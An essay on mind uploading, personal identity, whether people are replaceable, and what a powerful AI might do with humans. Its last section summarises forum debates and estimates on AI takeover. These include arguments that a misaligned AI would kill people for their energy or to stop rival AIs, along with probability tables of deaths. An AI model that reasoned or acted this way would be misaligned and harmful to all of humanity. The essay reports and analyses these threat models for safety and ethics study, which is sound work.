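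A defender of uploading might answer that Ada is a pattern, not a material thing. Olson thinks this cannot be literally true, because patterns don't change. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the square does not become round. The chairs stop having one arrangement and start having another. Ada does change, since she falls asleep and wakes up, so at most she is something that *has* a pattern. This is a good objection to comparing people with songs, but it is less damaging to the claim that Ada is a thing whose survival depends on her pattern continuing. Olson suggests that the best support for that claim is a theory on which objects have parts spread out in time, and any such parts, however scattered, make up a further object. On that theory, one object consists of Ada until the scan and a computer afterwards. But another consists of Ada until midnight and some other computer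 after that, with no scan. The defender still has to explain why Ada should be the first of these objects.

If Olson is right, neither a stored record nor a running upload is the person it came from. *Animals, Persons and Bioethics* notes that Olson combines animalism with a claim inspired by Parfit, that what matters in survival is the continuation of our psychology, even if someone else ends up having it. It also objects that this seems at odds with how people think of themselves. Still, an animalist who accepts this claim could regard an upload of Ada as nearly as good for her as waking up, although the upload would be another person. A record that nobody runs would not have this value for her, because her psychology doesn't continue in anyone.

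### A brain without its body

In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) ask what engineers would have to build to carry out the old thought experiment of a brain living in a vat, wired to a supercomputer that feeds it the signals it would normally receive. Philosophers usually assume that such a brain would have ordinary experiences.

The vat needs fluid to cushion the brain and carry away waste, and a blood supply that increases wherever neurons become active. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen, and it manages part of its own fuel supply. Through a chain of glands, it raises blood sugar by releasing cortisol and adrenaline, holding back insulin, and stopping muscle and fat from taking up glucose. A vat that only pumped in nutrients at a fixed rate would soon fail, because the vat and the brain have to regulate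 each other.

Replacing the eyes would also require a device that stimulates every fibre of the optic nerve in step with the eye movements the brain was trying to make. The particular sense organs would matter too. When researchers let infant ferrets hear through virtual copies of adult ferrets' ears, they found that the way the brain's hearing region codes the location of sounds seemed to change during development entirely because the ears change. Work on the feeding muscles of a sea slug suggests that muscles do some of the predicting and controlling that people normally credit to neurons.

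Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat would really be a substitute body. They also propose, much more contentiously, that consciousness belongs to the whole living system, not just the brain. The orthodox view is that the body keeps the brain going and the brain produces the experience. Cosmelli and Thompson answer that the two are so tightly coupled that changing the neurons always changes the rest, so no one can separate what produces experience from what merely supports it. But tightly coupled things can still do different jobs, just as the heart pumps the blood even though it would soon stop without the lungs.

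The best reply in defense of uploading is to give the upload a body. Engineers could simulate blood flow, hormones, muscles and sense organs along with the neurons, and the vat argument does not require Ada's original organs. People live for years with donated kidneys and injected insulin, so a standard simulated pancreas would probably be enough. Her eyes and ears might be harder to replace with standard ones, since her brain has adapted to them. The virtual fly that Eon Systems showed in 2026 could walk and groom itself, but legs are a small part of the body Cosmelli and Thompson have in mind. The work they cite suggests that the rest of the body can be as complex as the nervous system, so simulating it could be about as hard as simulating the brain.

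A scan of Ada's brain is an incomplete record of her. If an AI kept nothing else, whoever ran the file would have to fill in her hormones, circulation and senses with standard values, and anything in her character that depended on them would be a guess. An upload with no body would probably not work properly, let alone as Ada. The objection succeeds against an upload with a good simulated body only if the body has to be alive. Cosmelli and Thompson say that the whole system must control the flow of matter and energy through itself, and a program only describes such a flow.

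### Whether an upload would feel anything

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) challenges the assumption that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness may depend on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls a form of biological naturalism. If he is right, an upload of Ada might talk like her and remember what she remembered without feeling anything.

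*Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, which introduces an interview with Seth, explains that some neurons interact specifically with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too. It quotes Seth's view that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". Sceptics of machine thought often add that a computer simulating a volcano doesn't erupt, a comparison Agar (2011) also uses in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*. But a computer simulating a pocket calculator does add. Neither comparison settles whether experience is more like an eruption or more like addition.

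The strongest reply is Chalmers's neuron-replacement argument. Its premises are that an artificial part can do everything relevant that a neuron does, and that Ada's consciousness could neither vanish at a single replacement nor fade while she sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. The metabolic point counts against the first premise, because if a neuron's signals depend on its chemistry, a simple chip won't reproduce them. But a chip that calculated the chemistry's effects and sent the right signals at the right times would satisfy the premise. A biological naturalist therefore has to hold that metabolism matters for experience even when something else produces identical firing, and then has to say what happens to Ada's experience partway through the replacement.

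Agar answers that it could fade without her noticing. People with Alzheimer's disease often notice what they have lost only when they fail at something they used to do easily. Someone whose implants did every task correctly would never fail, so nothing would alert them that their mind was shrinking. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because Alzheimer's damages the abilities a person would use to notice the damage, whereas Ada's abilities are all intact in Chalmers's story. That is why Chalmers finds it so implausible that she could be completely wrong about her own experience. A biological naturalist can reply that if real belief requires experience, then by the end no one is left to hold a mistaken belief.

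Agar also raises the possibility that an upload could lose its experiences just by running too fast, whether or not it is alive. Fast mental processes, such as working out the path of a tennis ball, tend to be unconscious. If conscious thought has a speed limit, an upload running a million times faster than a brain might exceed it, and slowing the upload down might bring its experiences back.

Seth thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. A detailed emulation of Ada's brain is far more brain-like than a chatbot, so his argument should count less heavily against the emulation. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth examines might not be unique to living systems, in which case engineers might be able to build them into a machine.

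Biological naturalism challenges the plan to run a stored record on a computer. It doesn't challenge the record itself, which has no experiences on any theory. If a future AI could instead use the record to grow a living brain and body, the objection would not apply because the new person would be alive, but Olson would still say that she wasn't Ada.

### A bet on uploading

Agar argues that people should refuse to upload even if they think Seth's side is probably wrong. He models the argument on Pascal's wager about belief in God and calls it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding anything. Agar imagines someone who is 80% confident that an upload would be conscious and argues that the remaining 20% doubt makes uploading irrational.

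Agar doesn't put numbers on the outcomes, but numbers make the argument easier to assess. Suppose a long and healthy biological life with the modest enhancements a brain can take is worth 100 to Ada, a successful upload is worth 120, and death is worth 0. The last row of the table adds an assumption that Agar doesn't make, an even chance that anyone ever runs her record.

| Ada's situation | Uploads are conscious (80%) | Uploads feel nothing (20%) | Expected value |
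|---|---|---|---|
| She keeps her living brain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| She uploads, and the scan destroys her brain | 120 | 0 | 96 |
| The scan destroys her brain, and someone may run the record later | 60 | 0 | 48 |

With these numbers, she should keep her brain. Uploading becomes the better choice only if a successful upload is worth more than 125, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. In general, if the chance of failure is *p*, success must be worth more than 1/(1 − *p*) times the life she would give up.

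So the wager depends on how much better life as an upload would be. An enthusiast such as Kurzweil, who expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent, might value it at 1,000 rather than 120, which would make uploading clearly the better bet. Agar replies that value doesn't grow in proportion to power. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million already buys most of what they want. Likewise, a healthy life of many centuries would satisfy most of Ada's current desires. A vastly more intelligent Ada might even stop caring about her children, which would horrify the Ada who has to choose. Agar's reply is a reasonable account of what many people want, but it doesn't make the enthusiast irrational for wanting something else.

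The philosopher Neil Levy objected to the wager on different grounds. His reply, *Searle's Wager*, argues that a rule against doing anything that might entail death cannot guide anyone because it covers far too many actions, such as crossing a road. This defeats the wager if any chance of death above zero is enough reason to refuse, as some of Agar's wording suggests. The objection is weaker against the version in the table. On that version, if crossing the road carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, reaching the other side needs to be only about a millionth better than staying put to justify crossing. Agar accepts that a tiny probability of failure might not justify refusing.

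Agar's favourable case also assumes both that the upload is conscious and that it is Ada. *Personal Identity and Uploading* (Walker 2011) separates objections about the computer from objections about personal identity, and the wager looks worse for uploading when both kinds are included. If Ada thinks that only her own survival counts and that animalism has a 25% chance of being true, her chance of success falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and a successful upload would have to be worth more than 167 for the wager to favour uploading.

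The wager favours uploading for someone who is about to die anyway. If Ada has terminal cancer and her remaining life is worth 2, uploading is plainly better at 96, and even the doubtful record at 48 is worth having. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to be rare, because he thinks medicine will probably conquer ageing before anyone can upload a mind. An AI with power over everyone would decide which of these positions people were in. The wager would give it a reason to keep people alive if it could, at least those whose values resemble Agar's, and to scan them if they were going to die whatever it did. An AI that uploaded everyone would also be making a single wager on behalf of eight billion people. If uploads feel nothing, the procedure would fail for everyone at once, and the uploads would still report that it had worked.

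### States that nobody can copy

Everything so far assumes that a good enough scanner could capture whatever matters about a brain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has explored the possibility that this is physically impossible. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics shows that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. If processes in Ada's brain amplified the effects of tiny quantum states enough to influence what she did, a scanner could miss something about her however advanced it was. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) quotes a related suggestion the physicist Niels Bohr made in 1932, that tracking the part played by single atoms in an animal's organs would doubtless kill the animal.

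Aaronson is interested in whether minds can be copied partly because copying would create puzzles. In one that he adapts from Nick Bostrom, an experimenter flips a fair coin while Ada is under anaesthetic. If it lands tails, Ada wakes alone in a white room. If it lands heads, the experimenter makes a thousand copies of her and wakes each in an identical white room. Many people say that when Ada wakes she should still think heads and tails equally likely. Now suppose that after heads, 999 of the thousand rooms are blue. A copy would then have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in a white room, so if Ada wakes in one, the same reasoning makes tails about 99.9% likely. Many people reject that answer, but it seems inconsistent to say 50% in both cases. If minds couldn't be copied, no one would face this choice. Aaronson says this doesn't show that minds can't be copied, but it does give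 us a reason to care whether they can.

He remains sceptical of the picture he develops, and claims only that it is sensible and that evidence could refute it. The picture would be wrong if outsiders could predict human brains as well as they can predict a computer with a random-number generator, allowing for chance in both. He considers it an open scientific question whether they could. He also says overwhelming evidence shows that the brain computes and stores information in a classical (non-quantum) way at the scale neuroscientists mostly study.

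If the idea is right, it counts against both stored data and uploads on ordinary computers, because a file that can be copied perfectly cannot contain a state that nobody can copy. But it isn't clear that Ada would lose much. If the brain stores memories classically, a scan could still capture them, and Parfit's criterion requires connections of memory, intention and character, not an identical quantum state. Ada's own brain doesn't keep the same quantum state from one second to the next, and nobody thinks she dies each time it changes. An upload without those states might sometimes choose differently than Ada would have, but it could still remember her childhood and love the same people.

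## Arguments about the value of people who already exist

Suppose an AI killed Ada to make an upload that remembers her childhood, loves the same people, and is exactly as happy as she would have been. Anyone who counted only happiness would see no loss. Philosophers were already arguing about this kind of replacement in farm animals, because farmers kill hens and raise new ones every day.

### The replaceability argument

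Some defenders of meat eating argue that killing a hen does no overall harm if a new hen is brought into existence to replace it and has a life as pleasant as the rest of the first hen's would have been. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this the replaceability argument in *Taking Life* (2011), an extract from his *Practical Ethics* on the National Humanities Center's website. Singer is a utilitarian, meaning he judges actions by how they affect everyone's welfare. He explains that utilitarians who care only about pleasure can disagree about the argument because they disagree about whose pleasure counts. On the "total" view, people should aim for the greatest sum of pleasure, even if that means bringing new beings into existence. On the "prior existence" view, they should count only beings who already exist or who will exist whatever anyone decides.

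Suppose an AI painlessly kills Ada, who has forty happy years ahead of her, and creates a stranger who has forty equally happy years. On the total view, there is no net loss. On the prior existence view, forty happy years are lost, because the stranger exists only as a result of the decision and so her years don't count. If the stranger has forty-one equally happy years, killing Ada is an improvement on the total view.

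Singer has denied that people are replaceable in this way, mainly because death thwarts their preferences about their own future. But a new person would have preferences too, and satisfying those might make up for the loss. In response, he proposed a "debit view", on which an unsatisfied preference is like a debt, and satisfying it only pays the debt off. Creating a new person is then neutral at best, so it can't make up for Ada's thwarted preferences. But the view also implies that nearly every birth is bad, since hardly anyone gets everything they want. Jeff McMahan rejects the debit view in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, but defends Singer's conclusion about persons with different arguments.

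Singer once drew a fairly sharp line between beings with an interest in their future and beings that are merely conscious. In a reply to commentators for the National Humanities Center (2011), he wrote that he had come to think, partly because of studies of scrub jays, that the ability to anticipate the future comes in degrees, and that judgements about killing should reflect this. Such a scale has no obvious top. If people may replace hens because hens anticipate only the near future, a superintelligence that planned over millions of years could ask why it may not replace people.

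### Individuals as containers

In *The Case for Animal Rights*, Tom Regan (1985) criticises utilitarians by comparing the individual, as they see it, to a cup that holds sweet liquid at some times and bitter liquid at others. On this view, only the liquid has value, so nothing of value is lost if someone pours it into another cup and smashes the first. Teaching notes from the College of Charleston summarise his objection as saying that utilitarians treat individuals as replaceable receptacles.

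Regan also tells a story about his Aunt Bea, who is old, sour and rather rich, and who wants to go on living. He could kill her, inherit her money, and give a handsome share to a children's hospital. If the benefits were large enough and nobody found out, a utilitarian would apparently have to approve. Regan instead proposes that every "subject of a life" has equal inherent value. A subject of a life is a conscious being whose life can go well or badly for it, whatever its usefulness to others. Warren (1987), in *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, explains that this supports Regan's Respect Principle, which forbids treating such beings as mere receptacles. She finds his case for strong animal rights unpersuasive, but that dispute is about animals, and everyone would count Ada as a subject of a life.

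A utilitarian can answer that pleasure matters only because it is good for someone, so utilitarianism doesn't ignore the person who feels it. That answer fits the prior existence view better than the total view, under which the AI should create someone new just to increase pleasure. Still, saying that a person has inherent value mostly restates the conviction that she is irreplaceable. It doesn't explain why a second person with the same inherent value couldn't make up for losing her.

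### Keeping what already exists

G. A. Cohen tried to explain this without relying on rights. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when something more valuable could replace them. Bader, reviewing Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, sorts Cohen's reasons into three kinds. A thing can have personal value because of its relationships to particular people. It can have particular value, because people may cherish it as the particular thing it is and not just for how much value it has. And some things should be accepted as they are, without trying to improve them. Cohen focuses mostly on particular value.

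Bader expresses the bias as a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing and *y* the value of its replacement, the exchange is justified only when *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*), where Δ(*x*) is the extra weight the existing thing gets. Suppose Ada's life is worth 100 and the extra weight is 20. A replacement would have to be worth more than 120. A copy that is just as happy as Ada is also worth 100, so the exchange gains nothing and the AI should leave her alone.

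Cohen's bias is weak protection against a superintelligence because it is not absolute. By this standard, an AI that could build minds worth 1,000 could easily justify replacing people with them. Bader raises a stranger problem. Suppose the AI could replace Ada with a mind worth 110 or one worth 125. Only the mind worth 125 would justify replacing her. But if the AI wrongly creates the mind worth 110, that mind now exists and gets its own extra 20. Replacing it with the mind worth 125 would then be wrong, because the gain would be only 15. So if an AI wrongly replaced humanity, Cohen's bias would give it a reason to keep the replacements.

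Cohen also applies the bias to things that don't exist yet but will exist in any case. It follows that people need not regret a replacement that would have happened whatever they did. Ada will die one day and other people will be born, so an AI might claim that it was only changing the date of her replacement. Bader points out that Cohen's view is unclear on cases where a replacement is inevitable and only its timing is open. This gap is serious because everyone dies eventually, so almost every killing is such a case.

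The sceptical explanation is that people are just attached to what they have. A 2008 post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera accepts that nobody would want to swap their loved ones for strangers they would get on with even better, but takes this as a sign that love distorts preferences. Attachment might also be the justification. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and that the pain of breaking an attachment is a reason to favour the things they are attached to. This argument works well if the AI replaces Ada and leaves her husband to grieve, but badly if it replaces everyone painlessly in one night, because nobody is left to be hurt.

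Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, defends an "object-affecting" version of conservatism, in which the reason to preserve an existing thing lies in how its destruction would affect that thing. This idea is natural for a person, though it may sound odd for a vase. Being destroyed is worse for Ada, but no one is worse off if the AI never makes her replacement. This reason to preserve her doesn't depend on survivors. Bader suggests treating Ada as having a status that others must respect, instead of trying to assign her extra value.

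### Dignity and price

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant distinguished things with a price, which can be exchanged for an equivalent, from things with dignity, which have no equivalent. He held that persons have dignity because they can act for reasons. Velleman (2015) reconstructs this idea in *Beyond Price* while arguing about assisted suicide. He recalls a host who defended smoking by saying that its pleasures were worth a shorter life. Velleman had recently had cancer and found the remark insulting, although it took him some time to work out why.

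Velleman starts from Stephen Darwall's definition, which says that something is good for Ada if it would be rational to want it for her sake. Her good therefore matters only if Ada matters. Her own value can't be a benefit to someone, because then it would matter only if that person mattered, and that person's value would need the same explanation. So Ada must have value in herself, and the value of what is good for her depends on it. People who make themselves miserable to get money give up happiness for something that was worth having only because of happiness. Velleman thinks that trading a person for benefits is the same sort of mistake.

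Velleman's argument explains what Regan found objectionable about the cup. An AI that follows the total view values forty happy years and treats Ada as a container for them. If Velleman is right, those years were worth wanting only out of concern for Ada, so killing her to produce the same years elsewhere wrongly puts the years ahead of her. The objection holds even if the replacement years would be happier, so his argument protects people from a superintelligence better than Cohen's bias does.

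Velleman also says that dignity obliges people to respect those who exist, but not to maximise the number of people. An AI that killed Ada could not earn forgiveness by creating a billion others. But by the same reasoning, if the scanned Ada no longer exists, her dignity does not seem to require anyone to run her file, except perhaps to make amends. Respecting people also doesn't always mean keeping them alive. Velleman thinks death may be justified for a patient whose pain is so severe that she can no longer choose any aim except relief. If a cure were likely later, storing her might be kinder than either death or continued pain.

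### Three things an AI might do with Ada

In each of the following cases, the AI scans Ada and kills her.

| Way of valuing people | It rebuilds her at once | It rebuilds her in a million years | It never rebuilds her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | No loss | No loss from the delay itself | A loss, unless someone equally happy takes her place |
| Prior existence view | A loss only if the copy is someone else | A loss if the copy is someone else; otherwise only what the delay costs her | A loss |
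| Bias towards what exists | Wrong if the copy is someone else and not much better | The same, and other valuable things may be lost in the meantime | Wrong, unless something much better replaces her |
| Respect for individuals | Wrong if the copy is someone else | Wrong even if the copy is Ada, when the delay only suits the AI | Wrong |

Only the total view permits both kinds of rebuilding whether or not the copy is the same person as the original. But it also gives the AI no particular reason to keep Ada's record. If a newly designed stranger would be as happy and take fewer resources to run, the total view implies that the AI should delete Ada's record and create the stranger. Anyone who wants an AI to preserve people as data therefore needs a theory of value other than the total view, which is the one that makes rebuilding look harmless.

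Under the other three theories, all three cases are wrong if the biological view is right, because every copy is then someone else. If the pattern view is right, the case in which the AI rebuilds Ada at once is not a replacement, because the rebuilt person is Ada. Regan and Velleman could still object that the AI did this without her consent, but that objection would apply equally to a harmless operation. So these theories imply that replacing Ada is wrong, but whether the AI has replaced her depends on which theory of personal identity is right.

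### What a gap takes from someone who survives it

Parfit's account of survival sets no limit on the delay between the scan and the copy. The physicist Adrian Kent reaches a similar conclusion about value in *Replication Ethics* (2019). He finds it hard to see why it should matter whether emulated lives run now or later, provided that they will certainly run. But he is discussing emulations sealed off from the rest of the world, whereas Ada's life is closely tied to it.

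Suppose Ada is forty. She is teaching her six-year-old daughter to swim, she is halfway through writing a dictionary of her grandmother's dialect, and she is campaigning to clean up the local river. If the AI rebuilds her at once and puts her back in her house, she can carry on with all three. If it rebuilds only Ada, a million years later, her daughter will have grown up without her and died, nobody will speak the dialect, and the river will probably have changed course. Ada may still have forty years ahead of her, as she did before, but she will have lost most of what she wanted to do in that time and nearly everyone she wanted to do it with.

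Her family lose her too. When Velleman was ill, he noticed that his life was also the life of his sons' father and his wife's husband, and he was never sure which of them would be harmed most if it ended. A stored record doesn't spare her family that loss unless they expect to see her again.

The loss would be much smaller if the AI stored everyone on the same day and rebuilt them together. Ada's daughter would still be six, and a few people would still speak the dialect. They would still lose whatever the AI had not kept, such as the river and its fish, and any project that depended on the date. An AI that rebuilt people one at a time, or rebuilt only a sample, would break up families it could have restored. So even if each person is only a pattern, how much people lose by being stored and rebuilt depends on whom the AI rebuilds together and what world they return to.

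The record also has to survive a long gap. If the chance of its being destroyed is one in a million each year, the chance that it lasts a million years is (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the annual risk is one in 100,000, the chance is about one in 22,000. Kent rules out such risks by assumption, but he says the danger of a catastrophe before the end of a long series of lives could be significant. An AI that promised to eventually rebuild Ada would have to make disasters extremely rare for the promise to be worth much.

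### How to count copies

Kent's main question is whether running the same person many times is as good as running many people. Kent imagines a group of equally admirable 21-year-olds, including Alice, who are dying of a disease that has spared their brains. There is just enough time to scan them. Engineers can then emulate *N* different people once each, or emulate Alice's life *N* times. The lives are equally good, and nobody outside sees them. Alice's emulations all receive exactly the same inputs, so they live the same life, and none knows about the others. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that emulations are conscious and keep the identity of the person scanned.

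If each life has value *V* and these values add up, running *N* different people and running *N* copies of Alice are both worth *NV*, so the better choice is whichever uses fewer resources. Suppose a scan takes 100 units of resources and running a life takes 1. A thousand different people would take 101,000 units, and a thousand copies of Alice would take 1,100. With the resources for a thousand different people, the engineers could run 100,900 copies of Alice. An AI that added up lives in this way would have a reason to find whichever person was easiest to emulate and discard everyone else's scan.

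Many people feel that something has gone wrong here, and Kent distinguishes two versions of the objection. "Replication futility" is the claim that running Alice's life again adds nothing at all. "Replication inferiority" is the weaker claim that *N* Alices are worth less than *N* different people. Someone who believes in futility may accept that each Alice has her own experiences but think that repeating the same life adds no value. Or they may think that identical runs amount to one set of experiences. Kent gives this second idea some support by pointing out that if each of a computer's wires could be split in two lengthwise, it isn't obvious whether the computer contained one run or two before the split.

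Inferiority is hard to explain. An eleventh orange is less welcome than the first because the person eating it is tired of oranges, but nobody in Kent's story, including Alice herself, can tire of Alice. Kent still finds a universe with a billion different people better than one with a billion identical Alices. Fairness may be part of the reason, since it seems unjust to give Alice a thousand lives and the others none.

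Kent also looks for an answer in Parfit's case of the patient whose brain is divided. Parfit noted that division would double the years to be lived, but he still thought it about as good as ordinary survival. Kent takes this to suggest that Parfit gave the extra years little weight, and so would be sympathetic to something close to futility.

The additive view has the same problem when the copies differ slightly. If a second Alice briefly sees one patch of colour in a slightly different shade, her life can hardly add much more value than an exact repeat would. So an AI told not to count identical lives could not fairly get round the rule by making trivial variations. To give it a better rule, programmers would need a measure *d*(*L*, *L′*) of how different two lives are, and a way to reduce the combined value of similar lives. Kent doesn't claim to have such a measure, and he warns that people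 could use one to dehumanise groups they dislike. He suggests treating the distance between any two people now alive as infinite for all practical purposes.

With that safeguard, replication futility gives an AI a reason to preserve all eight billion people instead of a single specimen. But it offers less protection to someone who has just been copied. Parfit's dying traveller has barely diverged from his replica on Mars, so if near-duplicates add almost no value, the universe loses almost none when he dies. Moravec accepted this conclusion about fresh copies. The traveller may still have something to lose, though, because the value of his life to him may differ from the value of having a second such person in the universe.

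### Whether duplicates make people less valuable

Copies might also lower the value of the original person. In *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use "duplicates" to mean at least partial recreations of real people, including digital imitations. A duplicate lets a person overcome their own scarcity, for example by answering questions in a thousand places at once. But many ethicists think scarcity adds to the value of a life or of parts of it, so Danaher and Nyholm argue that there is at least an initial case for thinking duplicates threaten that value.

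In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) imagine a chatbot that could fool its owner's close friends and that millions of people have downloaded. They ask whether the owner has become less scarce and therefore less valuable, then turn from the individual to the value of relationships. Lange extends the idea to groups in *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, since groups also struggle to maintain their size and cohesion. In *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), Björn Lundgren argues that Danaher and Nyholm's original claim, that such duplicates could make people less valuable, has no support. He says that if the claim were true, it would be among the most important insights in the ethics of technology, because duplicating people in this way is so easy. Nyholm (2024) replies in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity* that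 he and Danaher were interested in people both as unique individuals and as scarce resources.

Kant's two kinds of value, price and dignity, seem to vary independently. If Ada is the only good plumber in town, a second one lowers her price, meaning what people will pay for her time, but not her dignity, which never depended on her being rare. If it had, an identical twin would be worth less than an only child. Scarcity might still affect how people treat her. People are less careful with a printed photograph once they have a backup, and an AI with a complete scan of Ada might take less trouble to keep her alive, even though her worth had not changed.

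### What a defender of the pattern view can accept

A defender of the pattern view can accept most of this. Velleman holds that persons, rather than human organisms as such, are sacrosanct, so the defender can agree that Ada is irreplaceable and add that a faithful copy is still Ada. The defender can also share Cohen's bias towards particular people, as long as having the same pattern makes someone the same person. Parfit would have to adjust this, since he thinks identity is not what matters. He could say that an AI should favour whoever carries on Ada's memories and character over a happier stranger, even if two people carry them on and neither is Ada.

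The defender also doesn't have to approve of leaving the records unused. If the AI never rebuilds Ada, she loses all the years that an ordinary killing would have taken from her, and keeps only the chance that someone later decides to rebuild her. If it waits a million years, she may survive but still lose her daughter. A defender can therefore think that an AI does something terrible if it stores people as records without rebuilding them, and that it would be far better to keep them alive.

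The defender and the critics really disagree only about cases where the AI rebuilds a person immediately and faithfully. If the AI killed Ada in the night and rebuilt her this way before morning, the defender would have to tell her husband that he has nobody to mourn.

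## Forecasts of what a powerful AI would do with humans

Whether Ada's husband would ever face that morning depends on what a superintelligence would want and what it would have to give up to keep people alive. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the forecasts come from argument. Most of the argument has taken place on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers who worry about AI write. Much of it concerns AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. The writers often give probabilities, each of which is an informed person's judgement at the time of writing. At least one of the main forecasters has changed his by tens of percentage points just by thinking for longer.

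### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Nate Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI that neither likes nor dislikes people would still kill them, because they contain useful energy and could cause trouble.

Energy matters because it could help an AI launch probes sooner and so reach more galaxies before cosmic expansion carries them out of range. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hadn't repeated for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy it receives from a day's sunlight. If the AI then surrounded the sun with collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI had no interest in it. Although there is far more energy elsewhere in the solar system, an indifferent AI would both burn the biosphere and mine the asteroids, provided each yields more energy than it takes to collect.

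People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take everyone apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. That seems doubtful because, as commenters on Soares's post pointed out, the AI could confiscate the computer chips, and even several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person fed.

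Soares also compares people with horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are kept because some people enjoy having them. He argues that an AI that enjoyed having people around would likewise keep them only if it enjoyed them more than anything else it could make from the same atoms. He thinks that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting its aims entirely right.

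### What sparing people would cost

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the post that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone, mostly by avoiding delay. An AI that expanded its industry at full speed would ruin the climate and kill many people incidentally, and Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth liveable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A rough calculation gives a figure within that range. If the expansion of the universe carries most galaxies out of reach in about ten billion years, a month's delay loses about 1/12 ÷ 10¹⁰ of them, or 8 × 10⁻¹².

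When so small a share of resources is involved, even a very weak preference is enough to decide what happens. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano notes that most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of aims, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form messily, so he thinks nobody can confidently rule out that some of them would favour the civilisation that made it. He later added that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has been able to observe, give more than a millionth of their resources to protecting creatures too weak to demand it.

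Christiano nevertheless put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. He thought the most likely cause was competition between AIs. Suppose two AIs each control half the world's industry, and each doubles its industry every month. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, its rival ends up twice its size, and its own share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of the total, whereas a lone AI would lose about a hundred-billionth of its resources from the same delay. He also thought that a fairly weak AI might kill a lot of people to win, and that some AIs might be impatient or have particular plans for the Earth, such as turning it into a giant data centre. He considered plain indifference less likely than any of these.

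Soares expected one AI to win too quickly for there to be a long race. He also found it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *like* humans, which is different from caring about the humans who exist. In the later exchange, he said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship. An AI that cared a little about people might likewise improve them, leaving someone more cheerful in Ada's place. Soares counts that as killing her. Christiano replied that people also care a little about existing cows getting what those cows want, not just about having better cows.

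*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* agrees that a dominant AI could ensure humanity's survival with few resources, but holds that it would do so only if it were aligned enough to hesitate before letting people die out. It suggests that training on human writing might give an AI roughly the concern for humans that people would feel for a newly discovered civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Researchers have begun to test how current models value lives, but a superintelligence might arrive at different aims through its own reasoning.

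### From costs to a death toll

Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, compares the resources an AI would need to preserve humans in different ways. Preserving the Earth's environment would take the most, though probably still less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. Keeping living people in shelters while industry boiled the oceans would take less, and keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

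He then estimates how likely an AI would be to use the resources needed to keep people alive. He gives an 85% chance that it would have at least a small motive to do so, and a 20% chance that a small motive would fail, for example because the AI was impatient or never got round to something so minor. The chance that a small motive exists and succeeds is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70%. He also gives a 30% chance of a large motive, enough for the AI to use more than a thousandth of its resources, which cuts the chance of failure to about 15%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

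| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Wider estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die in expectation |
| An AI that wants people dead, or drastically changed | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion has not already killed everyone | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

If the three causes were independent, the chance of extinction would be 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22.5%. Greenblatt puts it at around 25%. He thinks about 35% of people would die in the remaining 75% of cases, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the expected death toll to about half of everyone alive. The possible outcomes behind this average range from almost no deaths to eight billion.

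The result depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care at least a little. A commenter on Redwood Research's website accepted the general approach but couldn't put that chance above 10–15%. At 15%, with the same 15% chance of failure, a small motive would save people only about 13% of the time. Greenblatt has also revised his own estimates. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and later cut this to perhaps 20%. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

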